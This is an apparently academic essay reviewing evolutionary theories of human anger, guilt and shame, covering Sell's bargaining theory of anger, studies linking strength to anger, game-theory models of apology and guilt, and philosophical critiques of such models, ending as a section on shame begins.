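Equity theory, an older approach, holds that anger moves people to even out unequal results. If an offender gains 5 by costing the victim 5, the gap between them grows by 10. If the offender gains only 2 for the same harm, the gap grows by 7, so the victim should be less angry. Sell's theory predicts that the victim will be angrier in the second case, because the offender's ratio can be at most 0.4 instead of 1. Both theories predict more anger at a larger harm, and they differ only on the effect of the offender's gain. Sell and colleagues accept that inequality may still matter in a continuing relationship where one side does much better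 than the other.

### A pay phone and a spoiled lunch

The 2017 paper reports 23 experiments in six cultures. One set had 951 participants, most of them students, in the United States, Australia, Romania, India and Turkey. They imagined waiting at a pay phone when a classmate pushed in front of them to make a call, which made them miss their bus. They rated their anger and then learned that the call had saved the classmate's winning lottery ticket. The ticket was worth $1,000 for some of the Americans and $5 for the others, and the stories were otherwise identical.

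In another set, participants imagined finding a slug or a cockroach in their lunch in front of their classmates. Some then learned that the prankster had known whose lunch it was, and others learned that he had not.

The sixth culture was the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon and have no village police. Shuar men heard about a visitor who took their chainsaw without asking, either to cut firewood or to clear a tree that was blocking the truck home. Shuar women heard about a visitor who took their cooking pot to brew a drink, either for her husband or for the president of the Shuar Federation.

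In *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, Righi and Silva Júnior (2025) repeated the phone and lunch experiments with 225 Brazilians, about three-quarters of them women. The table shows how much angrier people were in the condition where the theory predicts more anger. The figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| | Small gain compared with large gain | Chosen victim compared with random victim |
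|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Australia | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| Romania | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| India | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Turkey | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| Shuar women | 0.98 | not tested |
| Shuar men | no clear difference | not tested |
| Brazil | 0.55 | 1.37 |

With an effect of 0.55, a person who heard about the small gain would report more anger than a person who heard about the large one about 65 times in 100. With an effect of 1.37, this would happen about 83 times in 100. Equity theory predicts the opposite sign in the first column, so the results contradict it in every group except the Shuar men, whose results support neither theory.

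The Brazilian participants rated their change in anger on a scale from −3 (much less angry) to 3 (much angrier). The cheap ticket left their anger almost unchanged on average, at −0.04, so a small gain did not make the offence worse. The valuable ticket partly excused it, reducing anger by 0.86. In the lunch story, anger rose by 1.67 points when people learned that the prankster had chosen them, and hardly changed when they learned that he had not. These results fit the theory, but they also fit the ordinary moral idea that a good reason excuses some harm and malice makes it worse.

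Sell and colleagues suspect that the Shuar men showed no difference because firewood is more valuable than the researchers had assumed, since the Shuar cook on wood fires, but they call this explanation speculative. Researchers could explain away nearly any failed prediction like this unless they find out beforehand how much people value the gain. A further experiment with 52 Shuar men and women did find the expected effect, but the excuses in it differed in more than the size of the gain. In one story, a friend is given money for medicine but spends it either on beer or on seeing a doctor about a machete wound. Most people would judge these excuses differently even without considering how much the friend gained.

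### How offenders argue

If anger depends on these inferences, we would expect offenders to try to change them. In the 2017 experiments, people who imagined having wronged someone preferred to argue that the harm was small, that they had badly needed to act as they did, or that they hadn't known who would suffer. People who imagined being the victim rated the same arguments as the most calming. Some effects were extremely large (d as high as 8.0), but each participant rated opposite statements from one list, which may have exaggerated the differences.

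A single argument can affect two inferences. An unfaithful husband who tells his wife that the other woman was beautiful makes his gain from the affair seem larger, so the affair is weaker evidence that he cares little about his wife. But he also suggests that he might leave her for the other woman. If he claims that the woman meant nothing to him, he removes that threat but admits that he hurt his wife for very little. Sell and colleagues argue that a theory in which anger is just a learned association with certain cues can't explain why the same fact both calms and provokes. They have a point about the simplest such theories, but a theory in which people learn to reason about each other's motives would predict the same reactions.

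### Who feels entitled to more?

The theory also predicts that people who can do more harm or give more help will get angry more easily, because they have more bargaining power and should expect better treatment. If Anna expects a ratio of 0.5 and a more powerful person expects 0.9, an act that reveals a ratio of at most 0.7 will anger only the more powerful person.

Righi and Silva Júnior looked for such differences in three "dark" personality traits: narcissism (a grand view of oneself and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism (a calculating, manipulative approach to others) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). None of their four predictions held. More narcissistic people did react more strongly when they learned that the prankster had chosen them (β = 0.20, p = 0.014), but the researchers had predicted a stronger reaction to a random prank. A peer reviewer pointed out that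 the recalibrational theory implies the result they found, because narcissists feel entitled to more. This was the only one of six such interactions to reach significance, so it needs to be tested again. More Machiavellian people reacted more strongly to the lunch story whether or not the prankster had chosen them, and psychopathy made no clear difference.

Righi and Silva Júnior take the weak effects of personality as a sign that anger works much the same way in everyone. But if entitlement sets the threshold for anger, traits that involve entitlement should affect it, and they acknowledge that the lack of a link is surprising. Poor measurement may be part of the reason. They had to drop several questions from the Brazilian version of the personality scale, and answers to the remaining narcissism questions were not very consistent with each other.

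Most of the research on bargaining power concerns physical strength. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides tested eleven predictions of their theory in a study whose abstract appears in Cognition and Culture's *Formidability and the logic of human anger* (2009). The participants were groups of American students with average ages between 19 and 21. The researchers measured men's strength with weight machines, a grip test, flexed biceps size, and ratings by the men themselves and by others. Stronger men reported that they got angry more easily, had been in more fights, felt entitled to better treatment and more often got their way in conflicts. Women who considered themselves more attractive gave similar answers, except about fights. The theory explains this by the benefits an attractive woman could offer as a partner or ally.

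Ancestral fighting relied on the arms and chest, for wrestling and using clubs and spears, so strength there should matter more than leg strength. Sell, Hone and Pound (2012), in *The Importance of Physical Strength to Human Males*, tested this with the 2009 data. When they considered both kinds of strength together, men whose chest strength was one standard deviation higher were about a third of a standard deviation more prone to anger (β = 0.33), while leg strength made almost no difference (β = 0.02). This fits the prediction, but the evidence is weak. If chest strength had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would still turn up about 8 times in 100 (p = 0.08), above the usual cutoff of 5 in 100.

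An independent test had mixed results. In *Anthropometric Correlates of Human Anger*, Price, Dunn and colleagues measured 118 people at an English university with a three-dimensional body scanner. They found few of the expected relationships in the whole sample, so they excluded the 27 people older than 23 to match the ages in the 2009 study. Among the remaining 40 men, those with larger upper bodies were more prone to anger (r = 0.43), which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in their proneness to anger. Of 24 correlations between men's upper-body measurements and the three anger measures, 12 were significant in this younger group and only two among all 56 men. None of the correlations with past fighting was significant, even though strength should matter most directly in fighting.

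Matching the ages of an earlier study is reasonable, but excluding people after looking at the results makes a chance finding more likely. Price and colleagues suggest that older men's bargaining power may depend more on income and position than on muscle. If so, income should predict older men's anger, but their study did not test this.

Women who rated themselves more attractive than a larger share of other women were more prone to anger (r = 0.26), but the scanner's body measurements were mostly unrelated to anger. Only two of 21 correlations between the body measurements and anger were significant in the predicted direction, and chance alone would produce about one. Women who rate themselves highly may be more confident, and may therefore feel freer to get angry. Facial attractiveness might also explain the finding, but the scanner did not measure it.

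### Muscles, practice and war

These studies show that strength and anger go together among some young men, but not that strength causes the anger. Angry men might spend more time lifting weights. In Pacific Standard's *Putin’s Pecs*, Sell replies that the relationship remained after the researchers accounted for gym time, and that it also appeared among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who have no gyms. Similarly, according to *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model*, which extends the idea of bargaining to depression, stronger Aka hunter-gatherers in Central Africa had a reputation among their peers for getting angry. This is useful support because it doesn't depend on self-reports.

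Alternatively, strong boys may learn from experience that anger works. A boy who gets his way each time he loses his temper will probably lose it more often, and a weaker boy who gets beaten up for it will stop. This could produce the same correlations without any inherited rule linking anger to strength.

The researchers anticipated this objection. In *UCSB Study Links Strength and Beauty to Anger, Pro-War Attitudes*, they point out that stronger men are also more likely to favour military force, even though one man's strength doesn't affect how well an army fights abroad. In small ancestral groups, however, it could help decide which side won. Sell, Hone and Pound add that Hollywood action stars believe more strongly than other actors that war is useful.

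This reply is clever but not decisive. A man who has found that force works in his own life may conclude that it also works for countries, and his friends may think the same. Action stars might believe in war because of the films they make or the audiences they want to please. The finding counts against the idea that people calculate the benefits of each policy for themselves, but people who learn from experience often apply a lesson too widely.

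### A face that looks stronger

If anger is a way of bargaining, looking strong while angry should help. In *The human anger face evolved to enhance cues of strength*, Sell, Cosmides and Tooby (2014) tested whether each movement in the angry expression makes the face look stronger. Many researchers think instead that the expression is an arbitrary signal, and that a different set of movements would have worked just as well. The study divided the expression into seven changes, such as a lowered brow, a wider nose and thinner lips. For each change, 141 students compared two computer-generated pictures of a young man, one with the feature altered towards anger and the other with it altered the opposite way. Between 71 and 94 per cent chose the angry version as stronger, depending on the feature.

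A rival theory is that angry faces evolved to look mature. In a second experiment, only four of the seven changes made the young man look older. The researchers then used the face of a 60-year-old man, since men of that age do not get stronger with age. Six of the changes still made him look stronger, while two made him look older and three made him look younger. This is good evidence that maturity is not the whole explanation.

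The pictures don't quite show muscle movements, however. An angry person pushes the chin up, but the software widened the whole chin and altered the cheekbones, so viewers may have been judging a heavier build. Experience could also explain part of the effect if people learn to associate features of angry faces with danger. In *The effects of physical emotion intensity and perceived emotions*, the intensity of an angry expression explained 14 per cent of the differences in how dominant people thought a face looked, while the anger and sadness they saw explained 45 per cent. Dominance is not the same as strength, but the result suggests that viewers respond largely to the emotion they think they see.

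### Imagined anger and real bargaining

Participants in the phone and lunch experiments judged how angry they would be in hypothetical situations, such as being made to miss a bus. Real anger is difficult to produce in experiments, partly for ethical reasons, according to *Volition and control in law and in brain science*. Righi and Silva Júnior state that they aimed only to prompt the judgements that the theory describes, not to make participants angry. Participants might therefore have answered from their general knowledge of what annoys people. That knowledge must come partly from experience of real anger, so the answers are still evidence about what provokes it, but they are weaker evidence about how strongly people would react or what they would do.

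These experiments also don't test whether anger changes how the offender behaves afterwards, which is its supposed function. Zhang describes a game that measures welfare trade-off ratios through a series of choices about how much money people would give up for someone else's benefit. Researchers could have people play it before and after a partner gets angry with them. If the theory is right, the partner's anger should raise the ratio, and raise it more when the partner can threaten more harm or withdraw more benefits. The experiment in which angry faces raised offers in an ultimatum game comes close to testing this, but a better offer in one game may be a concession to a threat, with no lasting change in how much the proposer cares about the other player.

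Some psychologists, including Lisa Feldman Barrett of Northeastern University, reject the idea of an inborn anger program and think that people construct emotions, including anger (Michigan Public, 2019). *Volition and control in law and in brain science* adds that animal research has not identified a single dedicated circuit for anger like the one for fear. That is not a serious problem for Sell's theory, which describes how people process information and could be true even if several circuits carried out that processing.

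Sell and colleagues think that the agreement between cultures counts against anger being a cultural product. They also argue that victims can't simply be applying a social norm, because victims get less angry at offenders who pick their targets at random, while courts and other outsiders tend to treat such offenders more harshly. This comparison is rather loose. A criminal who attacks strangers is a danger to everyone, so outsiders have good reason to want a severe punishment, while a prankster who spoils a random person's lunch is mostly a nuisance. A culture could easily teach people both to fear such criminals and to resent a personal insult.

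People in different cultures might also learn independently that anyone who would hurt a friend for a trivial gain is likely to do it again. This is as true in Ecuador as in California, and children have plenty of opportunities to find it out. Sell and colleagues cite evidence that children who have been blind from birth make normal angry faces, which they can't have copied by sight. This strongly suggests that the expression is inborn, but people could still learn what to be angry about. Studies could help settle the matter by testing whether young children take an offender's gain into account before they have had much practice at arguing about it.

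## Guilt as a way to repair cooperation

Anger pressures an offender from outside, but guilt can lead people to make amends without that pressure. Suppose the acquaintance who borrowed the coat left it on a train. If they feel guilty, they may buy the lender a better one, apologise more than once and accept a cold reception without complaint. Some people would do this even if the lender had forgotten about the coat.

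It is hard to see how guilt could have helped anyone's ancestors reproduce. In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) contrast it with fear, which has the obvious benefit of keeping people away from tigers. Guilt-prone people behave generously even when they don't expect anyone to catch them cheating, and after doing wrong they accept punishment readily and sometimes punish themselves. Biologists are wary of explaining a trait like guilt by its benefit to the group, since members who enjoy that benefit without feeling guilt should do even better. Rosenstock and O'Connor therefore look for a benefit to the guilty person.

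Some of guilt's benefits come from preventing wrongdoing. *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (O'Connor, 2016) describes a hunter who shares meat because keeping it all would make them feel guilty, and who gains in the long run if the group returns favours and punishes cheats. Guilt can also protect a joint project. Suppose two hunters get 3 each if they hunt a stag together, while a hunter who goes after hares gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag is the better choice if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to turn up. A hunter who would feel guilty about breaking an agreement is less likely to be tempted away from a reliable partner and end up with 2 instead of 3. But if the partner is unreliable, the same guilt can leave the hunter with nothing.

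None of this explains why people who have already done wrong would then make themselves worse off. Rosenstock and O'Connor built a model of apology to explain it.

### Five strategies and an occasional accident

The model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3, 2, 1 and 0). After every round there is a 95 per cent chance of another, so a relationship lasts 20 rounds on average. In each round, a player has a 1 per cent chance of doing the opposite of what they usually do. For example, a hunter who normally shares may be too hungry to share one evening, or may forget.

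Such accidents hurt players who retaliate permanently. Two of them could expect 40 points each from their relationship without accidents, but only between 34 and 35 with them, because in every round there is about a 2 per cent chance that one of them slips and ends the cooperation for good. An apology could prevent this loss only if the other player has reason to believe it.

The population may contain five types of player:

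| Type | How they play | What they do after cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Always cooperates | Nothing |
| Cheat | Always cheats | Nothing |
| Permanent retaliator | Cooperates until the partner cheats, then cheats for ever | Nothing |
| Guilt-prone player | Retaliates in the same way, but forgives a partner who apologises | Apologises |
| Faker | Always cheats | Apologises, then cheats again |

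Apologizing lowers a player's payoff by c, which could represent a gift, a day's unpaid work or a punishment accepted without protest. A guilt-prone player's apology always works, while a faker's works with probability p. Rosenstock and O'Connor assume that fakers succeed at least some of the time because guilt, unlike anger and fear, has no characteristic facial expression or posture, although Frank thought moral feelings were hard to fake.

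Guilt-prone players both apologise and forgive, and the model doesn't explain how the two habits came together. Once most players have both, one who stops apologising loses a good partner after their own first accident, and one who stops forgiving loses a good partner after the partner's first accident. But in a population of retaliators, nobody would have forgiven the first player to apologise. Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge this gap, and compare their strategy with the green-beard genes that are a problem for Frank's theory.

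### Why the same cost is worse for a faker

O'Connor's earlier article explains the cost with an example about cupcakes. Bob works for Allison, who pays him one cupcake a day. One Friday he steals an extra one, and when Allison is about to fire him, he offers to clean the whole factory. The cleaning is worth it if Bob means to keep the job for the rest of his working life, but it is far too much work for one more cupcake if he means to steal again the next day.

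In the model, forgiveness is also worth more to a guilt-prone player than to a faker. When a guilt-prone player slips, an average of 19 rounds remain. If forgiven, the player gets 2 points in each of those rounds instead of 1, so forgiveness is worth about 19 points, ignoring later accidents. A forgiven faker gains only 2 points, by cheating in the next round and getting 3 instead of 1, and then has to apologise again. Guilt-prone players also have much less to apologise for. They slip once in a hundred rounds, or about once in every five relationships of average length, while a faker cheats in nearly every round.

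A simplified calculation shows how high the cost must be to keep fakers out. Leave accidents aside, and suppose that a faker whose apology fails never regains the partner's trust and stops apologising. Let n be the chance of another round and V the total that a faker can expect while the partner still trusts them. Then

V = 3 − c + n[pV + (1 − p)/(1 − n)].

The faker gets 3 this round and pays for an apology. If there is another round, the faker is either back in the same position, with probability p, or earns 1 a round from then on. Guilt-prone players earn 2/(1 − n) with each other, which is more than V when

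c > (1 − 2n + np)/(1 − n).

If every fake apology works, p is 1 and the cost must be above 1 however long relationships last, because a faker earns 3 − c a round and guilt-prone players earn 2. If 95 per cent of fakes work and n is 0.95, a cost of just over 0.05 is enough. If n is only 0.9, relationships last 10 rounds on average and the cost must be above 0.55. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's fuller analysis, which includes accidents, the necessary cost also falls as relationships get longer and as fakes fail more often.

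In an evolutionary model, the cost of apologising only has to be high enough that fakers earn less than guilt-prone players, even if fake apologies remain profitable. At a cost of 1.5, a faker who always succeeds still does better by apologising than by losing the partner's trust, because the next theft brings in 2 extra points. But this faker earns only 1.5 points a round, compared with 2 for guilt-prone players.

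### How easily guilt spreads

Universal cheating is always evolutionarily stable in this model, because a lone guilt-prone player among cheats loses the first round and finds no one worth making up with. Permanent retaliation is also stable as long as apologizing lowers the apologizer's payoff, because a guilt-prone newcomer loses payoff on apologies that retaliators ignore. Unconditional cooperators can no longer drift into a population of retaliators, because after a single slip they keep cooperating while the retaliators cheat forever. Guilt is stable only for some combinations of how much an apology lowers the payoff, how easily it can be faked, and how long the relationship lasts.

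Players who fake guilt can take over from guilt-prone players when apologies are too convincing and require too little sacrifice. But faking is never stable, because plain cheats then replace the fakers by avoiding the sacrifice of apologizing. Faking can therefore lead to universal cheating.

To find out how likely guilt is to evolve, Rosenstock and O'Connor estimated its basin of attraction. They ran 10,000 simulations with mixtures of cooperators, cheats, guilt-prone players and fakers, until each population was clearly heading for either all guilt-prone players or all cheats. They tried costs between 0.005 and 1. Guilt evolved most often at a cost of 0.4 when fakes worked 95 per cent of the time, and at 0.2 when they worked 90 per cent of the time. When fakes worked less often, any increase in the cost made guilt less likely to evolve.

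These apologies each reduce a player's payoff by 0.4, a fifth of what the player earns from one round of cooperation, so they are a much smaller sacrifice than cleaning a factory. Larger sacrifices discourage fakers more, but guilt-prone players have to make them too. If people can already detect most fake apologies, the sacrifice harms guilt-prone players and achieves very little.

The best arrangement is for fakers to face a larger penalty than the guilty. This could happen if people can read each other's feelings to some extent and demand more from someone who doesn't seem sorry. If Bob's remorse is convincing, Allison might let him off with cleaning the floor of the cupcake room. In the simulations where faking worked 95 per cent of the time, guilt was more likely to evolve when the penalty for fakers was raised and the penalty for guilty players stayed at 0 or 0.2.

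Adding permanent retaliators to the model helps guilt evolve when apologies require little sacrifice, because retaliators do most harm to cheats and fakers. When apologies require great sacrifice, retaliators do so well that guilt becomes less likely to evolve. Overall, guilt evolves more easily in the model when apologies require little sacrifice, individuals have some ability to recognise real remorse, and relationships last a long time. Rosenstock and O'Connor think early human groups met the last condition, since the same people dealt with each other repeatedly.

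However, the model does not explain why people feel guilty about offences nobody would notice. A partner in the model sees every act of cheating, so an apology is always for a known offence. The acquaintance who borrowed the coat might create a grievance by apologising, because the lender has forgotten about it.

One possible explanation draws on the model's numbers. Suppose that people forgive a voluntary confession but end the relationship if they discover the wrong themselves. If confessing loses 0.4 points and the relationship is worth another 19, confessing is the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is more than about 2 per cent. A tendency to confess too often could then be beneficial on average, like running from a rustling bush. But this depends on how forgiving people are, and someone with a good chance of getting away with it may do better to hide the offence, a possibility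 explored in models of shame. Alternatively, guilt over a secret wrong might be a side effect of a disposition that other people can see and value, as in Frank's theory, though strangers' weak ability to predict each other's honesty is evidence against this.

### Guilt towards people who feel none

Guilt can also repair cooperation without an apology, if it makes cheating unpleasant enough that people stop. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, model it as a penalty that people inflict on themselves. Nobody cheats by accident in this model. Some players start by cheating, feel guilty and cooperate for the rest of the 10 rounds. Others feel just as guilty but keep cheating, and incur the penalty every time.

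The model also separates two kinds of guilt. People with non-social guilt feel bad about cheating regardless of what their partner feels. People with social guilt first check how their partner feels, and feel no guilt if the partner is cheating them without remorse. This checking takes effort, which lowers their payoff. Including unemotional cooperators and unemotional cheats, the model has six strategies.

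Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by b. If guilt lowers the player's payoff by less than 1, the player does better by feeling guilty and continuing to cheat than by starting to cooperate. Such players are a particular danger to those with social guilt, who start to cooperate when they see that a partner feels guilty. Guilt therefore has to lower a player's payoff by at least 1.

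It also mustn't be too expensive. If g is the cost of feeling guilty and s the cost of checking, people who have social guilt and reform have the advantage over unemotional cheats when

g + 11s < 9(b − 1).

The right-hand side is what two reformed players gain by cooperating in the last nine rounds. Each of them loses payoff to guilt once and to checking once. The 11 is that one check plus the 10 that someone with social guilt has to make against an unemotional cheat, one in each round. If g is 1 and b is 2, each check must lower a player's payoff by less than about 0.73.

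When everyone can meet everyone else, non-social guilt never becomes established. People who have it do better than people with social guilt because they don't lose any payoff by checking, but unemotional cheats then exploit them. Once cheats are common, social guilt can spread again, and the cycle repeats. Social guilt is most common when checking lowers payoffs only slightly and guilt lowers them about as much as cooperation does.

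The results change when people deal only with their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 players on a grid, where each interacted with four others. When b was 2 and checking had little or no cost, social guilt dominated if the cost of guilt was between about 1 and 8. Non-social guilt also survived in some of the grid populations, but it did best when b was 4 in networks of 1,000 players where a few people had many connections and most had only a few. In these populations, people who felt guilty clustered with others who cooperated, and so met fewer cheats.

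In both models, guilty people need some protection. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, it comes from the payoff people give up to apologise and the chance that faking fails, while in Cimpeanu and colleagues' network model it can come from having decent neighbours. The network result makes unconditional guilt easier to explain, since people in small communities deal mostly with a limited circle. But players in this model copy more successful neighbours, so the results would apply equally to a custom of repentance and to an inherited emotion.

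### Does guilt restore cooperation in practice?

These models assume that guilt makes people cooperate, which experiments can test. Ketelaar and Au (2003) made some players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma feel guilty. Cimpeanu and colleagues report that this increased cooperation among players who had previously been uncooperative. A repair mechanism should affect these players most, since people who have cooperated all along have nothing to make up for. Because the researchers induced the guilt, the result is better evidence that guilt causes cooperation than a finding that guilt-prone people are more cooperative.

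*Guilty repair sustains cooperation, angry retaliation destroys it* describes a repeated game about sharing electricity at home. Angry players retaliated and cooperation declined, whereas guilt led players to cooperate more. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, apology solves roughly the same problem of restoring cooperation, but in this game guilt did so through players' later actions.

People also differ in how easily they feel guilty. In *Moral emotions and partnership* (2013), participants filled in psychological scales and then played a game in which they could gain by letting a partner down. Those who tended to judge their own transgressions more harshly treated their partners better. Promises and beliefs about what the partner expected also influenced how participants behaved.

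These experiments support the link between guilt and cooperation today, but they don't show that guilt spread because of it. They also don't test the apology model's most distinctive prediction, which is that the harder people find it to judge an offender's remorse, the greater the sacrifice they will demand as amends before forgiving.

### An apology without a feeling

A more basic objection is that Rosenstock and O'Connor's model leaves out the feeling of guilt. Their "guilt-prone" players follow a rule about when to cooperate and when to apologise, and someone who followed the same rule out of cold calculation would earn just as much. That person would have good reason to apologise, since the 19 points from future cooperation far outweigh the 0.4 points lost by apologising. In the model, an apology is sincere if the player will cooperate afterwards, whatever the player feels.

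O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, concedes that evolution acts on psychology only through behaviour. A model in which altruism is advantageous does not show which feelings or thoughts produce it, because "anything that causes altruistic behavior might do". Researchers need other evidence to learn which traits people actually have.

O'Connor therefore proposes a four-step method. Researchers choose a psychological trait, find out which behaviour it causes and under what conditions, use evolutionary models to explain that behaviour, and then return to the evidence to improve the model. For guilt, the behaviour includes making amends. In the simplest model, people forgive anyone who visibly feels guilty. But guilt has no distinctive expression, so O'Connor turned to costly apologies, which need no visible sign. High costs, however, made guilt unlikely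 to evolve. Other studies had found that people punish offenders less when they express remorse, which suggests that people take such expressions into account. These findings led to the model that combines moderate costs with partly reliable signs.

The method is useful because evidence can rule out a model that works mathematically. But it assumes that guilt causes the behaviour, and the model can't confirm that guilt spread for this reason. Rosenstock and O'Connor reply that evolution often has several ways to solve a problem. Giraffes did not have to evolve long necks to eat, but they did, and we can still ask what the necks were good for. Similarly, they argue, we know that guilt evolved, so the task is to find conditions that could have favoured it.

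This is a good answer to the complaint that people could have evolved to apologise without guilt. It is less convincing if guilt is a by-product of sympathising with those we hurt and learning which acts other people condemn. Apologies would then be just as useful, but selection would not have favoured guilt itself. O'Connor points out that sociopaths seem to lack a normal capacity for guilt even though they can reason and learn well, which suggests that guilt has a biological basis. But sociopaths also lack normal sympathy, so this evidence fits the by-product explanation too.

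Culture makes the history of guilt even harder to reconstruct. What people feel guilty about depends heavily on local norms, and norms about punishment can make guilt more or less beneficial. O'Connor calls the explanation partial because the models leave out how genes and culture shape each other. The models do support conditional claims, such as that guilt is more likely to evolve where relationships last a long time. These claims hold whether guilt spreads through genes or teaching.

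### What D'Arms and Kitcher found missing

Philosophers had raised similar objections to earlier models of fairness. Skyrms suggested that his cake-division game might begin to explain the origin of our concept of justice. Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, replied that a tendency to divide things equally is different from a special attitude towards people who don't. The model explains why greed dies out when a greedy newcomer appears among fair players, but not why the others would resent the newcomer rather than merely dislike a rival whose interests conflict with theirs.

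D'Arms (2000), in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?*, complained that we learn very little about what morality is from evolutionary explanations of it. His criticism is especially strong for guilt. If greedy people do badly, noticing their losses should be enough to change their behaviour, so guilt seems redundant in a model where people simply learn what benefits them.

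One possible answer is that people are bad at weighing distant losses. Bob may know that his job is worth more than a cupcake and still want the cupcake now. Guilt makes him feel bad immediately, as in Frank's account of impulse control, so it would help restrain him where calculation does badly. But to show that this explains why guilt evolved, a model would need to include short-sighted players with and without guilt, and neither of the guilt models does.

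Kitcher was more worried that the games were unrealistic. In many games the players are equals who meet in private, but among our ancestors one animal was often strong enough to take what it wanted, and others were watching. Kitcher thinks alliances mattered most. An animal's success depended on whether others accepted it as a partner, and they judged it by its strength, its reliability and how little it demanded. A weak animal might do best by accepting poor offers, because others would then choose it more often.

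The same concern applies to the apology model, where two equals stay together until chance separates them. If one partner had more power, the stronger might not need to apologise after an offence, and the weaker might have to apologise for things that weren't their fault. If partners could leave, a faker who was found out could look for a new victim, though onlookers could warn that person first. Some of these changes would make an apology more valuable and others less, so it isn't obvious whether a more realistic model would make guilt easier or harder to evolve.

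### Can a model contain an emotion?

Alexander, who had built many such models, came to think that adding psychology to them would not help. A modeller can label a strategy "punish", but the label doesn't explain why people punish, because the model describes only what they do. *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (Volkov, 2026) illustrates the worry with an imaginary world whose inhabitants recite rules for sharing and punishing every morning and then follow them. The models would fit that world as well as they fit ours, even though its inhabitants have no moral motive for following the rules.

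Volkov replies that it depends on what we mean by an emotion. Psychologists often define emotions by what triggers them and what they incline people to do. On this view, guilt follows a person's own wrongdoing and inclines them to make amends. A modeller can represent guilt as a state inside a player, separate from the player's behaviour. The separation matters because people may feel guilt without acting on it. Citizens whom a dictatorship forces to inform on their neighbours may feel terribly guilty and still do it, and Volkov thinks it would be wrong to say that they have no morality.

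Volkov models anger in a network of 200 players. Calm players receive the ordinary payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Angry players suffer an extra loss when someone cheats them and may then punish the cheat, which brings a further loss but also satisfaction. Players can change their behaviour without changing their type, so an angry type who cheats and never punishes acts like a calm cheat but still suffers the extra loss when cheated. In some runs, calm and angry cooperators coexisted. In others, only angry types survived, including some who cheated.

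Volkov calls this a very poor model of anger and offers it only to show that such models are possible. A more specific problem is that the types appear to spread according to payoffs that include feelings, so anger may succeed partly because revenge feels good. In one set of runs, a calm cooperator gets 1 when a partner cheats. An angry cooperator also gets 1, but then loses 1 to hurt and 0.5 by punishing, and gains 2 in satisfaction, ending up with 1.5. Without the feelings, the angry cooperator has 0.5, less than the calm one. Hirshleifer had warned against counting feelings this way, insisting that emotional people must gain materially for their type to survive.

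A modeller could fix this problem by letting feelings guide what players do while only material results decide which types spread. Cimpeanu and colleagues already partly separate guilt from behaviour, since their model includes people who feel guilty and keep cheating. These people act like unemotional cheats, but others who can detect their guilt treat them differently.

The models still leave out what guilt feels like, and Volkov doubts that it makes sense to ask a model for that. He thinks moral emotions are puzzling because they push people to act against their own interests, and a model can represent that push. This answers Alexander's claim that such models can describe only behaviour. It only partly answers Kitcher, because resentment involves the thought that someone has done wrong, and a player who reacts to every loss in the same way need not have that thought. Guilt involves a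 similar thought about oneself. To capture it, a model would at least have to distinguish players who regret harming someone from players who regret only the consequences for themselves, and give each group a different reason to apologise.

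## Shame as a defence against losing others' regard

The acquaintance who left the coat on a train might feel shame as well as guilt. Shame could lead them to avoid the lender and hope that their mutual friends never hear about it, instead of buying a new coat. It is odd that one painful feeling moves people to make amends and another moves them to hide. Some psychologists think shame does no good at all, and point to its links with depression, anxiety and aggression.

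The information threat theory holds that shame protects people against losing others' regard. Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues (2016), in *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures*, argue that our ancestors' survival depended on how much others cared about their welfare. *The true trigger of shame* (Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this dependence with the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In one study, 65 per cent of the people had at some time been so ill or injured that they would have died without food from family and friends.

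People who learn something bad about a person may give that person's welfare less weight, which the theory of anger calls a lower welfare trade-off ratio. Sznycer and other supporters of the theory call this devaluation. Shame is supposed to guard against it by deterring acts that would make others think less of a person, limiting the spread of damaging facts, and reducing the loss once the facts are out. Guilt, by contrast, concerns the harm to the victim. Someone who would feel guilty about an affair has a reason not to have one, while someone who would feel only shame might have it and keep it secret.

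Unlike guilt, shame has a recognisable posture, with a bowed head, slumped shoulders and lowered eyes. Even adults blind from birth adopt it. *The evolution of shame and its display* (Landers and Sznycer, 2022) mainly explains the posture as a way to appease people by accepting a lower standing. It seems to soften the reaction of people who already know about the offence, but it can give the person away to those who don't. Landers and Sznycer suggest that the posture may also help people escape notice, though they know of no test of this.

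### How much shame is enough

Suppose the acquaintance still has the coat, which is worth 4, and is thinking of keeping it. There is a one in four chance that their mutual friends would find out and withdraw favours worth 20. The expected loss is 5, so the acquaintance does better to return the coat. Someone whose anticipated shame weighed only 2 in the decision would keep it and lose 1 on average.

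Too much shame can also leave someone worse off. If the friends hardly minded and would withdraw favours worth only 8, the expected loss would be 2, and keeping the coat would bring an average gain of 2. Someone whose shame still weighed 5 would forgo that gain. In general, an act with benefit B is worth doing when B is greater than pD, where p is the chance of discovery and D is the loss if others find out. Anticipated shame works best if it matches pD, so for a given chance of discovery, it should rise with how badly others would judge the act.

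People also have to make this estimate before they act, without seeing how others react. So the theory predicts that the shame people expect to feel will match the judgements of others around them, even if the two groups never communicate.

D should also depend on who is watching and on how easily a person could replace lost friends. Landers and Sznycer describe an experiment in which teenage girls earned more the longer they sang. Girls who thought they sang badly kept going longer if they believed their listeners were poor singers too. In another study, East Asian participants were more prone to shame than Western ones, and part of the difference was associated with a belief that new relationships are hard to form.

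### Comparing scenarios

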